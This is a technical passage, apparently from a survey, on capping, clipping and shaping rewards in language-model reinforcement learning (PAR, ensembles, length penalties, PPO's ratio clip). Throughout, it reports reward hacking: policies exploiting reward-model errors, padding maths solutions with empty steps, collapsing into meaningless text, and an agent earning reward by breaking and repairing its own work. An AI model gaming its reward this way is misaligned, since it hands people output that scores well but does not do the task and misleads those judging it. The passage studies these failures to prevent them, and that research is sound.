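A cap can also reverse a ranking when the reward for an action is random, as it often is for an agent that uses outside tools. Suppose one plan always earns 1, and another earns 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Their average rewards are 1 and 2. A cap of 1 changes the averages to 1 and 0.2, so training favours the worse plan no matter how many samples it draws. A sigmoid centred at 0 also reverses the ranking, with averages of 0.73 and 0.60. Min-max scaling with a fixed range keeps the right order because it scales all differences between rewards in the same proportion.

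Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the example of an agent that trades shares. Real profits include rare, huge gains and losses, and an agent with bounded rewards has no incentive to consider their size. They contrast this with research on Atari games, where researchers conventionally clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. Clipping lets researchers use one learning rate for games with very different scoring, but eating a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man then earns the same reward as eating a ghost. PopArt, which Hado van Hasselt and colleagues introduced in 2016, removed the need for that clip. It rescales the critic's targets by their running mean and spread, then adjusts the critic's last layer so that its predictions in the original units don't change. This solves the problem of scale without changing which behaviour is best, but it doesn't protect against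 wrong scores.

### The Preference as Reward experiments

Fu and colleagues recommend the centred sigmoid and call it Preference as Reward (PAR), because σ(r − r_ref) is the reward model's estimate of how often people would prefer a new response to the reference. They tested it by training Gemma2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, with PPO on roughly 33,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. Their reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs, which left many errors for the policy to exploit.

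Four of the seven baselines transform the score: the running clip, min-max scaling, the log-sigmoid, and standardising, which subtracts the running mean and divides by the standard deviation but sets no limit. The log-sigmoid was centred on the estimated 85th-percentile reference score instead of a typical one. The other three baselines change the reward model. WARM averages the weights of five reward models, and Reg adds a squared penalty to the reward model's training. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains separate outputs for length and quality and discards the length output.

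After each policy had trained for one pass through the prompts, DeepSeek-V3 compared its answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. A win rate of 50 means no change.

| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score | Average length on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.00 | 4.56 | 899 |
| Unshaped | 0.10 | 1.93 | 2008 |
| Standardised | 0.03 | 1.51 | 3183 |
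| Running clip | 0.00 | 1.26 | 3096 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.56 | 4.82 | 1556 |
| Min-max | 66.98 | 4.88 | 1159 |
| Centred sigmoid (PAR) | 70.81 | 5.06 | 1207 |
| WARM | 60.67 | 4.73 | 1073 |
| ODIN | 0.00 | 1.36 | 3672 |
| Reg | 0.00 | 1.45 | 1868 |

The win rates near zero belong to policies that had collapsed. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one policy trained on the unshaped reward produced a string of grand technical phrases with no meaning. Each row comes from the end of training, not from the best checkpoint, so the table mostly shows which runs avoided collapse. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to raise the best checkpoint's win rate. PAR keeps the policy good for longer, so the choice of when to stop matters less. When they continued training for a second pass, the win rates of min-max scaling and WARM fell, while PAR's held up.

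A sigmoid centred on a reference response also did much better than a sigmoid of the raw score, and a single reference response worked about as well as ten. With a steep sigmoid shifted three points to the right, which is almost flat at the start of training and then rises abruptly, the policy learned slowly at first and hacked the reward later.

The formula for the optimum can't explain PAR's success in these runs. With the KL coefficient of 0.005 used there, a reward between 0 and 1 can multiply the odds between two responses by up to e^(1/0.005), or e²⁰⁰. Even the small gap between σ(2) and σ(6) multiplies the odds by about 14 billion, so the intended optimum would still put nearly all its probability on the highest scores. The small differences between high scores probably slow the policy's approach to that optimum and keep the critic stable on the way, though this is an inference. It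 fits the paper's conclusion that PAR delays reward hacking.

### Why a ceiling helped and a running clip failed

In the same setting, Fu and colleagues capped the reward at a fixed ceiling such as 5 and trained for two passes. The ceiling reduced reward hacking, and a lower ceiling reduced it further. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect. The policy trained with the running clip collapsed, even though that clip also limits the reward.

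The paper doesn't isolate the cause, but the formulas suggest that it is the running clip's interval, which moves with the policy's scores. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C score 0, 2 and 6. Suppose C's score is an error. A fixed ceiling of 2 turns the scores into 0, 2 and 2 for the whole run. If the policy learns to produce many responses like C, the running mean might rise to 6 with a standard deviation of 1. The running clip then turns the scores into 5, 5 and 6, which removes the real difference between A and B but keeps C's false advantage.

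Moving statistics can't be the whole explanation, since min-max scaling also uses them and did well. But when the range grows, min-max scaling weakens the entire reward relative to the KL penalty, while the running clip keeps its interval two standard deviations wide wherever the mean moves. Training can also be stable with a running clip, as it was for PPO-max, the recipe from Zheng and colleagues, which clips scores after normalising them.

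*ODIN* gives more evidence for fixed bounds. It clips the reward model's score to between −c and c before subtracting the KL penalty. Because policies often hack rewards by writing longer answers, it compares policies' win scores at the same response length. With a suitable c, PPO reached a higher win score at lengths close to the starting model's. Clipping also improved ReMax, a simpler algorithm that replaces the critic with the reward of the policy's most likely response. Clipping at c = 1 could hinder learning by giving good answers and better ones the same score. With reward clipping, changing the KL coefficient made little difference, and the best setting for PPO's ratio clip was harder to find.

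In those experiments, training the reward model to separate length from quality beat a larger search over reward clips and length penalties. This result conflicts with the 0.00 for ODIN in the table above. The two papers used different models, data and settings, so neither result shows how the method would do in a new run.

A reward can also be bounded from below. In *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) study agents that gather evidence about a hidden label, such as which digit an image contains. A classifier trained alongside the agent assigns probability q to the correct label. The usual reward is log q − log p, where p is the label's probability before any evidence. They replace it with a clipped linear reward, max(q − p, 0), which cannot fall below zero.

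Dropping the logarithm reduces bias. If the right value of q is 0.1 and an immature classifier is equally likely to return 0.05 or 0.15, the average of q is correct, but the average of log q is too low by 0.14. The floor at zero reflects the assumption that evidence should rarely make the correct label less likely, so a q below p is probably a classifier error. But the floor also introduces bias. With p = 0.1, the same two estimates give rewards of 0 and 0.05, which average 0.025 when the right value is 0.

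The clipped linear reward gave the best or nearly the best results on digit recognition, skill discovery in a simulated set of rooms, and object counting by a robot. The logarithmic reward in those comparisons also had a floor, so the clipped linear reward's advantage comes mostly from its linear shape. Li and colleagues did not test language models.

### A smaller effect without a critic

Fu and colleagues then compared PAR with the unshaped reward on a second dialogue dataset, using four base models and several algorithms. PAR helped substantially in many of the runs with a critic. On Gemma2-2B with A2C, which has a critic but no ratio clip, the unshaped run ended with a win rate of 0.40 and the PAR run with about 0.74.

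With GRPO, which has no critic, the differences were smaller. Gemma2-2B stayed stable with or without PAR. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the unshaped reward and to about 0.62 with PAR. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the unshaped run finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 against 0.81 with PAR. GPT-5-nano judged these tests. Two authors rated 200 comparisons by hand and agreed with it about 75% of the time.

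The paper takes the GRPO results as support for its view that PAR works largely by stabilizing the critic. GRPO's normalization may also contribute to these results, because dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation can undo the compression of high scores. If two responses to a prompt score 5 and 6 points above the reference, the sigmoid leaves a difference of only 0.004 between their rewards, but GRPO still gives them advantages of −1 and 1, the same as without the sigmoid. Shaping changes GRPO's advantages only when it changes the relative spacing of rewards within a group. With scores of 0, 2 and 6, the sigmoid lowers the top response's advantage from 1.34 to 0.96 and raises the middle one's from −0.27 to 0.41.

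### Rare, enormous errors

Kwa and colleagues give a theoretical reason for bounding rewards. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. They prove that if the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any chosen reward and any positive KL limit, some policy has a higher average reward than the one chosen while its KL divergence from the reference policy is below the limit.

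The proof builds such a policy by raising the probability of rewards above a high threshold t to 1/t, leaving the relative probabilities otherwise unchanged. The average reward rises by roughly 1 or more, because a reward of at least t now occurs with probability 1/t. The KL divergence from the reference policy is at most about (1/t) · log(1/P), where P is the probability of a reward above t under the reference policy.

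Suppose P = 1/t³. At t = 1,000, the new policy raises the probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand, with a KL divergence of about 0.013. At t = 1,000,000, the divergence is about 0.00003, and the gain in average reward is no smaller. With an exponential tail, P = e^(−t), the divergence stays near 1 however high the threshold is. Replacing the 1 in the construction with a larger number raises the average reward as far as one wants, and with a heavy tail the divergence still goes to zero as t grows.

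Such a policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time, so its answers are hardly better on average. If the true value V is light-tailed, the average of V can't rise noticeably at so small a KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The formula for the intended optimum also can't be normalised in this situation, because the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy is infinite.

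Bounding the reward limits how much a rare response can raise the average. By Pinsker's inequality, the gain in average reward is at most the reward's range times √(KL/2), which is about 0.07 for rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL divergence of 0.01. The bound has to apply to each response's reward before averaging. Applying a sigmoid to the average reward doesn't solve the problem, because one rare, enormous score can still raise the average enough to bring the sigmoid near its upper limit, with almost no increase in KL divergence.

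Avoiding catastrophic Goodhart doesn't rule out ordinary reward hacking. When errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes true value grow without limit. But independence is a strong assumption, and the result can fail without it. Suppose true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on responses with true values between −1 and 1. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from those responses, so selecting for high scores brings the average true value back to 0.

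Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were ambiguous. Because random samples rarely reach the far tail, they also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. It was so unlikely under the Llama model that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from that model and gain about 0.02 in average reward. A stronger search might find more, but these results are evidence against the catastrophic case in the models they tested. For such models, the unreliable high scores and unstable critics in Fu and colleagues' experiments are better reasons to bound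 the reward.

### Rewards that add up over many steps

Limiting each reward is not enough when a response collects many of them. A process reward model scores every step of a solution, and the usual return is the sum of those scores. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu et al., 2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems, adding this sum to a reward for the correct final answer. No score could exceed 1, but the policy learned to pad its solutions with steps that added nothing, some only a word or an emoji long. One padded solution earned a return of 146.

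Clip, one of two proposed remedies, replaces each step's score r with min(r − η, 0), where η is a threshold. Most steps then earn 0 and poor ones earn a negative reward, so padding can't raise the total. If scores were only capped at η = 0.9, without the subtraction, 100 padding steps scoring 0.95 each would still earn a total of 90.

Delta replaces each step's score with that score minus the next one, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last gets only the reward for the final answer. If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the new rewards are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. The rewards from any of those three steps onward sum to that step's original score, so the total from the first step is 0.9. PPO trains each step on this sum, so each step's score counts once and extra steps add nothing to earlier ones.

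| Reward in training | Accuracy on MATH, most likely answer | Accuracy on MATH, sampled answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| With process rewards, after 1 epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| With Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| With Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Both remedies prevented the collapse. The improvement over rewarding correct answers alone was at most 1.35 points, and Clip by itself slightly lowered accuracy on the most likely answer. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the strongest model trained, the combined method raised this accuracy only from 83.30 to 83.38.

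Later work bounds process rewards in other ways. *Stop Summation* (2025) replaces the sum of step scores with the lowest score from the current step to the end, which a longer answer can't raise. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) caps a bonus for tool calls so that a policy can't keep increasing its reward by making more calls. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports that a video-editing agent's process reward kept rising after update 30 while its success at the task fell. The remedy was to reduce the weight on the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. The average score on three types of task was then 0.568, compared with 0.559 for training on outcomes alone. On a fourth type, the gain over the untrained model was 0.141, compared with 0.050 for training on outcomes alone.

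*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes Delta as bounding the change between adjacent steps, but Delta's formula limits the total rather than each change. Two agent-training methods from 2026 do clip each change. Both reward each step by the change in a progress measure, so without clipping, undoing work and redoing it earns nothing overall. Clipping can make this earn a net reward. *SWE-MILE* (2026) clips changes in a software agent's test results, with different limits for gains and losses. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits each change to between −0.3 and 0.3 in most of its runs.

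An example in the latter paper shows how clipping can reward an agent for breaking and then repairing its work. All four of a task's conditions are met, and progress is 1. An error breaks a condition on which two others depend, and with the decay parameter at 1, progress falls to 0.376. The agent then corrects the error, which raises progress to 0.75, and confirms the correction in a separate step, which restores it to 1. The true changes are −0.624, 0.374 and 0.25, which sum to 0. Clipped to between −0.3 and 0.3, they become −0.3, 0.3 and 0.25, so the agent earns 0.25 in total. Chen and colleagues therefore don't claim that their clipped reward preserves the best policy. Clipping only the gains would prevent this problem, because the agent would always lose at least as much from the error as it earned from the repair.

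## Minima, thresholds and penalties inside the reward

Many rewards have several parts. An engineer may take the lowest score from several reward models, subtract a penalty once a response passes a length limit, or cap each part of the reward. These rules put kinks in the reward. The kinks don't harm the gradient in PPO or GRPO, but the rules still determine which responses get the highest reward.

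### The lowest score in an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same job. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares combining their scores using the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. With the mean, one model that overrates a response raises its reward. The minimum prevents this if at least one model scores the response accurately, but it also gives a good response a low reward if any model underrates it.

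The minimum has a kink wherever the model giving the lowest score changes. Suppose one model's score is t and another's is 2 − t. The minimum rises with slope 1 until t = 1, then falls with slope −1. A pathwise gradient uses only the model that currently gives the lower score, so near the crossing it can alternate between models from one step to the next.

The smooth minimum removes the kink:

s(r) = −(1/a) · log Σ exp(−a · r_i)

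The sum is at least exp(−a · r_min) and at most k times that, where k is the number of models. Taking logarithms shows that s lies between r_min − log(k)/a and r_min. For five models and a = 10, s is at most 0.161 below r_min, and the gap is largest when all five scores are equal. Each model now contributes to the gradient in proportion to exp(−a · r_i). At a = 10, if two models' scores differ by 0.1, the lower-scoring one gets 73% of their combined weight.

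The effect of a smoothing error of 0.161 depends on the KL coefficient β. In the formula for the intended optimum, the error can change the odds between two responses by a factor of up to k^(1/(aβ)). This factor is 5 at β = 0.1 and nearly 10 million at β = 0.01, so a run with a weak KL penalty needs a larger value of a to stay close to the true minimum.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives almost the same formula from a worst case. An adversary reweights the models to minimize their weighted average score plus 1/a times the KL divergence from equal weights. The lowest possible total is the smooth minimum with a mean in place of the sum. Using the mean adds the constant log(k)/a to every score, which leaves the optimum unchanged. The formula approaches the minimum as a grows and the ordinary mean as a shrinks to zero.

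They also show that the variance penalty approximates this formula, and matches it exactly if the scores are normally distributed. The approximation can be very inaccurate with only a few models. In one example, four models score a response 2.0, 2.1, 2.5 and 3.0, and a fifth scores it 6 or 8.

| Rule | Fifth score is 6 | Fifth score is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.12 | 3.52 |
| Minimum | 2.00 | 2.00 |
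| Smooth minimum with a mean, a = 10 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Mean − 0.5 · variance | 2.02 | 0.95 |

When the fifth model gives the response a higher score, the variance penalty lowers the reward, in this example to below all five scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because finer features of the distribution, such as skew, are hard to estimate from a handful of scores. Even a variance estimate from five models has a relative error of about 71%. A weakness of the smooth minimum is that a single low score can dominate it when a is large.

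Hahami and colleagues suggest the weight λ = 1/(2β), which ties the penalty to the KL coefficient. At β = 0.01, a value that Coste and colleagues used, this gives λ = 50, but the weights that worked in their experiments were around 0.1 to 0.5. Hahami and colleagues report no training runs and allow for a different ratio, so the formula is more useful for explaining the rules than for choosing λ.

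### What the ensemble experiments found

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of answers. They trained five much smaller reward models on these labels, and in some runs they first flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. The five models were trained on the same data and differed only in the random initialisation of their final layer and the order of the examples. Coste and colleagues then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against the ensemble and scored the results with the gold model.

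The first tests used best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the gold score did not fall with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did fall with the mean when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones.

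Reward hacking was harder to prevent with PPO. Taking the minimum reward across the models or penalizing the variance reduced it, but stopping it also required a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the policy's final score. Ensembles of four and five models performed about equally well, and both did noticeably better than ensembles of three.

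These 2023 results come from small models with a network as the judge. More recent work mostly examines reward models that make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each reward model's error into a part c that all the models share and an independent part u. Averaging J models leaves an error variance of Var(c) + Var(u)/J. If the two parts have equal variance, averaging five models reduces the error variance only as much as averaging 1.67 fully independent models would, and adding more models can't raise that number above 2.

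The minimum doesn't help with shared errors either. A shared error of c raises the lowest score by c and leaves the variance between models unchanged, so every rule in the table passes the error into the reward. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect it, because the scores would be the same if the responses were better by c. Detecting it requires an outside check, such as an exact verifier or human ratings.

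In one training run in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average log-probability that four language models gave to "Yes" when asked to evaluate a solution. Three were frozen models from different developers, and the fourth was the policy itself. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. The run used the mean, so it doesn't show that a minimum would have failed, but models from four families evidently had enough in common for the policy to exploit.

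*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) is more favourable to averaging. It bounds the loss from training on the wrong reward by the distance between that reward and the true one, then applies the bound to an average of separately trained reward models. But averaging can reduce only the part of that distance that varies between training runs, so this result is compatible with the warning about shared errors.

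Ensembles also take more computing resources to train and run, as *UMM-RM* (2025) points out. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this burden by putting several small output layers on one shared network and taking their minimum. The drawback is probably that any mistake in the shared network affects every output layer. Instead of using a fixed list of models, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against the worst reward function that is still sufficiently correlated with the known one. This protects against mistakes that no ensemble member would reveal, but the engineer has to choose how strong the correlation must be.

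### A kink that protects the optimum

Smoothing a penalty can move the optimum off a limit that the kink would have enforced exactly. Suppose the task is to maximise x subject to x being at most 1. A hinge penalty is zero up to the limit and then rises in a straight line:

x − λ · max(0, x − 1)

Below the limit the slope is 1, and above it the slope is 1 − λ. For any λ above 1, the maximum is exactly x = 1. A squared penalty has no kink:

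x − (w/2) · max(0, x − 1)²

Above the limit x = 1, the penalized reward has slope 1 − w(x − 1), which is zero at x = 1 + 1/w. The maximum is therefore at x = 1.1 when w = 10 and at x = 1.01 when w = 100. No finite weight moves it to 1, because a squared penalty has zero slope at the limit, so a small enough overshoot adds more reward than penalty.

The hinge is exact only if its slope exceeds the limit's Lagrange multiplier, which is how much the objective would gain per unit if the limit were relaxed. If the objective is 3x, the multiplier is 3, and a hinge with slope 2 lets x grow forever. The squared penalty with w = 10 gives x = 1.3, which violates the limit but is finite. The multiplier also has to be finite. If we maximise x under the rule that x² must not exceed 0, only x = 0 is allowed, but the penalised objective x − λx² peaks at x = 1/(2λ), which is above zero for every positive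 λ, because x² barely rises near zero.

A steep hinge also makes gradient steps overshoot. With λ = 5 and a step size of 0.1, each step below the limit adds 0.1 to x, and each step above it subtracts 0.4. Starting from 0.95, x rises to 1.05, drops to 0.65 and climbs back in steps of 0.1, repeating this cycle indefinitely with an average of 0.85. A step size of 0.01 makes the cycle ten times narrower. With the squared penalty and w = 10, a step of size 0.1 from 1.05 takes x to 1.1, where it stays. The hinge puts the optimum at the limit, but the step size must shrink for x to settle there, and a slope far above the minimum needed to put the optimum there makes the swings larger for no benefit.

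### Average costs and costs of single responses

A policy produces a distribution of responses, so penalizing the average cost is a different objective from penalizing each response's cost. If a response has a cost of +1 or −1 with equal probability and the limit is 0, the average cost is 0 and a hinge penalty on it is also 0. A hinge penalty on each response is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5.

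A penalty on each response suits a limit that every response must stay within, such as the memory available for generation. A penalty on the average suits a budget, where a response that uses less can make up for one that uses more. Estimating the hinge on the average from a small batch gives a penalty between these two. With two responses per batch, the batch average is 1 a quarter of the time, so the expected penalty is 0.25 instead of 0. With 16 responses, it is still about 0.10.

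### Limits on response length

A fixed penalty for truncated responses makes the reward jump at the length limit. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *DAPO* that it also adds noise, because it penalizes sound reasoning just for being long. They replaced it with a piecewise linear penalty that is 0 up to 16,384 tokens and then falls to −1 at 20,480 tokens, where generation stops. A response of 18,432 tokens therefore loses 0.5.

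This penalty is continuous, with a kink at each end, and is added to a reward of 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one. A correct answer that finishes just inside the limit earns about 0, which is still more than a short wrong answer earns. A response cut off just before its answer normally earns −2, so the total reward still jumps at the limit.

The kink at 16,384 tokens holds the policy at that length only if the penalty for extra tokens exceeds the expected reward they add. A thousand extra tokens reduce the reward by 0.244, and a correct answer scores 2 more than a wrong one. The extra tokens therefore raise the expected reward if they increase the chance of a correct answer by more than about 12 percentage points. That may well happen on a hard problem, so the lower threshold discourages longer responses but doesn't forbid them.

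Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B and added their techniques one at a time, measuring accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition.

| Training setup | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring truncated responses | 36 |
| + a wider upper limit on the probability ratio | 38 |
| + the piecewise-linear length penalty | 41 |

Removing truncated responses from the loss brought twice the gain of the length penalty. The competition has only 30 problems, so 3 points is about one problem. Each score averages 32 attempts, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs.

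GRPO can also magnify a tiny length penalty. Suppose all 16 responses to a prompt are correct and one runs 41 tokens past the threshold, losing 0.01. After division by the group's standard deviation, its advantage is −3.87, the same as if it had been the only wrong answer. The final version of DAPO avoids this by discarding prompts on which every response is correct. Using the length penalty without that filter would strongly penalize slightly overlong responses on the easiest prompts.

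### Reward ceilings and multipliers

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) put limits on average rewards. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured overlap with a reference reply, and another measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human judgment, they used an average of other text-quality metrics. As either reward rose, this score improved and then fell, and the reward level where it peaked became the target for that reward. Because the rewards were correlated, the best pair of targets differed from the two levels found separately.

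Instead of choosing the slope of a penalty in advance, the method learns it. Each reward i has a target θ_i and a multiplier μ_i, and training seeks a balance between two moves:

max over the policy, min over μ, of: −KL + Σ μ_i · (average reward_i − θ_i)

The policy maximises this expression while the multipliers minimise it. A reward's multiplier rises when the reward is below its target, giving it more weight in the policy's objective, and falls when the reward is above the target. If multipliers can't be negative, the target is only a minimum, because nothing pushes the reward back down once it exceeds the target. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore also tried a version that requires each reward to equal its target. Its multipliers can become negative, which makes the target a maximum as well.

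Both versions beat PPO with fixed weights. The equality version finished slightly ahead, perhaps because the intent reward drifted past its target in the other. A third version maximised the rewards subject to explicit ceilings. It stayed within them but did worse, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to instability. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower reduced the final evaluation score.

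Noisy estimates made the multipliers unstable, so the floor version passes them through a sigmoid that keeps each weight between 0 and 1. The weight on the KL term is the number of rewards minus the sum of these weights. With two rewards, if one is below its target and the other is well above it, their weights approach 1 and 0, and the KL weight approaches 1. The ratio of the lagging reward's weight to the KL weight then can't exceed 1, so the policy will miss the target if reaching it requires a higher ratio. The theoretical convergence guarantee also covers only the average of the policies over training, not the final policy, which is the one an engineer would use.

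A ceiling on the average protects much less against bad scores than a cap on each response. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used the method as a baseline with a single learned reward model. With one reward, the policy that reaches the target with the lowest KL divergence has the same form as the ordinary intended optimum, with KL coefficient β = 1/μ, so the multiplier μ only sets β automatically.

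The earlier responses A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and scores of 0, 2 and 6. The best policy with an average score of exactly 2 gives them probabilities of 0.54, 0.19 and 0.27. If C's score is an error, the policy still produces C more than a quarter of the time. Capping each score at 2, with β = 1, held C's probability to 0.045.

### Smoothing a pass mark

A pass/fail reward jumps at the passing threshold. *Deterministic Policy Optimization by Combining Pathwise and Score Function Estimators* (Levy and Ermon, 2018) replaces this reward with σ(αh), where h is the margin by which an output passes, σ is the sigmoid function and α sets its steepness. The method needs a smooth reward because it differentiates the reward.

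They prove that there is a sequence of smooth rewards whose best policies achieve, in the limit, the same value as the best policy under the pass/fail reward. The proof covers deterministic tasks that give their reward at the end, and it builds the rewards from smooth bumps around the passing region rather than from sigmoids. A similar result holds for sigmoids when there are finitely many policies to compare and no output lands exactly on the pass mark. Each σ(αh) then tends to 1 or 0 as α grows, so average rewards tend to pass rates. An output exactly on the mark would get a sigmoid reward of 0.5 however large α became.

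Convergence in the limit doesn't determine how much steepness is enough. For example, one policy might always pass with a margin of 0.1, while another has a margin of 3 with probability 0.9 and −3 otherwise.

| Steepness | Always passes narrowly | Passes 90% of the time | Slope at a margin of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 0.525 | 0.862 | 0.197 |
| α = 10 | 0.731 | 0.900 | 0.00045 |
| α = 30 | 0.953 | 0.900 | 0.000000000003 |

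The ranking becomes correct only when α passes about 22. At that value, a pathwise method gets almost no gradient from an output that fails by 1. An engineer can start with a gentle sigmoid and steepen it during training, which gives guidance early on and a more accurate target later.

Levy and Ermon trained with smoothed rewards on three simulated control tasks and measured performance with the original rewards. Their method needed about a third as many samples as A3C, a score-function method with a critic, on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. That gain came from differentiating a model of the task's physics. When they gave A3C the smoothed rewards too, its results stayed about the same.

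For PPO and GRPO, the reason to smooth a pass mark is to distinguish between failures. If every program in a group fails, a pass/fail reward gives GRPO no signal, but the share of tests each program passes can rank them. The steepness of the smoothing matters less here than in a pathwise method, because GRPO's normalisation can restore differences that a steep sigmoid shrinks, unless the code adds a constant to the standard deviation that is large relative to it. A policy rewarded for the share of tests passed will learn to pass the easiest ones, which helps only if those tests lead towards a working program.

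## Setting the clip on the probability ratio

The limits described so far change the reward. PPO's ratio clip acts after the code has converted the reward into advantages. It removes a token from the gradient when its probability has already moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours. PPO and GRPO normally apply the clip to each token separately.

### The clipped surrogate and its gradient

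For one token with advantage A and probability ratio ρ, the clipped surrogate is

L = min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

Here ε, often 0.2, is the half-width of the interval, and clip() replaces a ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. The optimiser maximises the average of L over the tokens.

The gradient depends on which of the two terms is smaller. The old policy is frozen, so ∇ρ = ∇π/π_old = ρ∇log π, and the first term has gradient ρA∇log π. The second term has the same gradient inside the interval, but it is constant outside the interval, so its gradient there is zero.

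| Advantage | Ratio | Smaller term | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below 1 − ε | ρA | ρA∇log π |
| Positive | Inside the interval | Both equal | ρA∇log π |
| Positive | Above 1 + ε | (1 + ε)A | 0 |
| Negative | Below 1 − ε | (1 − ε)A | 0 |
| Negative | Inside the interval | Both equal | ρA∇log π |
| Negative | Above 1 + ε | ρA | ρA∇log π |

The ratio at which clipping removes a token's gradient does not depend on the size of its advantage, so it is the same for advantages of 0.01 and 5.

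In two rows, the ratio is outside the interval but the gradient is still nonzero because of the outer minimum. For example, suppose a token has an advantage of 1, but updates driven by other tokens have halved its probability. The clipped term alone would be 0.8, a constant, so the token would contribute no gradient to raise its probability again. The minimum selects the unclipped term, 0.5, which does provide that gradient. Schulman and colleagues explain that the objective ignores a change in the ratio only when the change would improve the objective, which makes it a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate.

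*The Clipping Function in PPO* (Liu, 2026) reduces the formula to min(ρA, A + ε|A|), which shows that the clip bounds L above but not below. With ε = 0.2, L is at most 1.2 when the advantage is 1 and at most −0.8 when the advantage is −1.

### Rare and common tokens

The clip limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so the absolute change it allows depends on the old probability. With ε = 0.2, a token with an old probability of 0.01 loses its upward gradient at 0.012, and a token at 0.5 loses it at 0.6. The clip never stops a token with an old probability above 0.833 from rising, because the threshold would be greater than 1. For a token at 0.9, it would be 1.08.

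The lower clip can take effect at any starting probability. With a lower bound of 0.8 on the ratio, the objective stops pushing down a token with a negative advantage once its probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.72, or from 0.01 to 0.008.

In practice the clip mostly removes low-probability tokens. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO and recorded which tokens the clip removed. Most had probabilities below 0.15. Many occurred where the policy was uncertain about the next token, which is one reason the clip can affect entropy.

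### Large ratios with a negative advantage

Suppose a token in a poor response has an advantage of −1, and its probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.01 since the old policy sampled it. The ratio is 10, so the unclipped term is −10 and the clipped term is −1.2. The objective takes the smaller, −10, and its gradient lowers the token's probability with ten times the weight it would have at a ratio of 1.

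This weight of ten is correct on average, because the old policy sampled the token a tenth as often as the current policy would. But a batch may contain only one such sample, which can then dominate the update. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the range of possible weights under the clip as 0 to 1 + ε for a positive advantage and 1 − ε to infinity for a negative one.

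*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) argues that this gap matters more for GRPO than for PPO with a critic. GRPO gives every token in a failed response the same negative advantage, including tokens from sound steps. An accurate critic would rarely assign a large negative advantage to a useful token.

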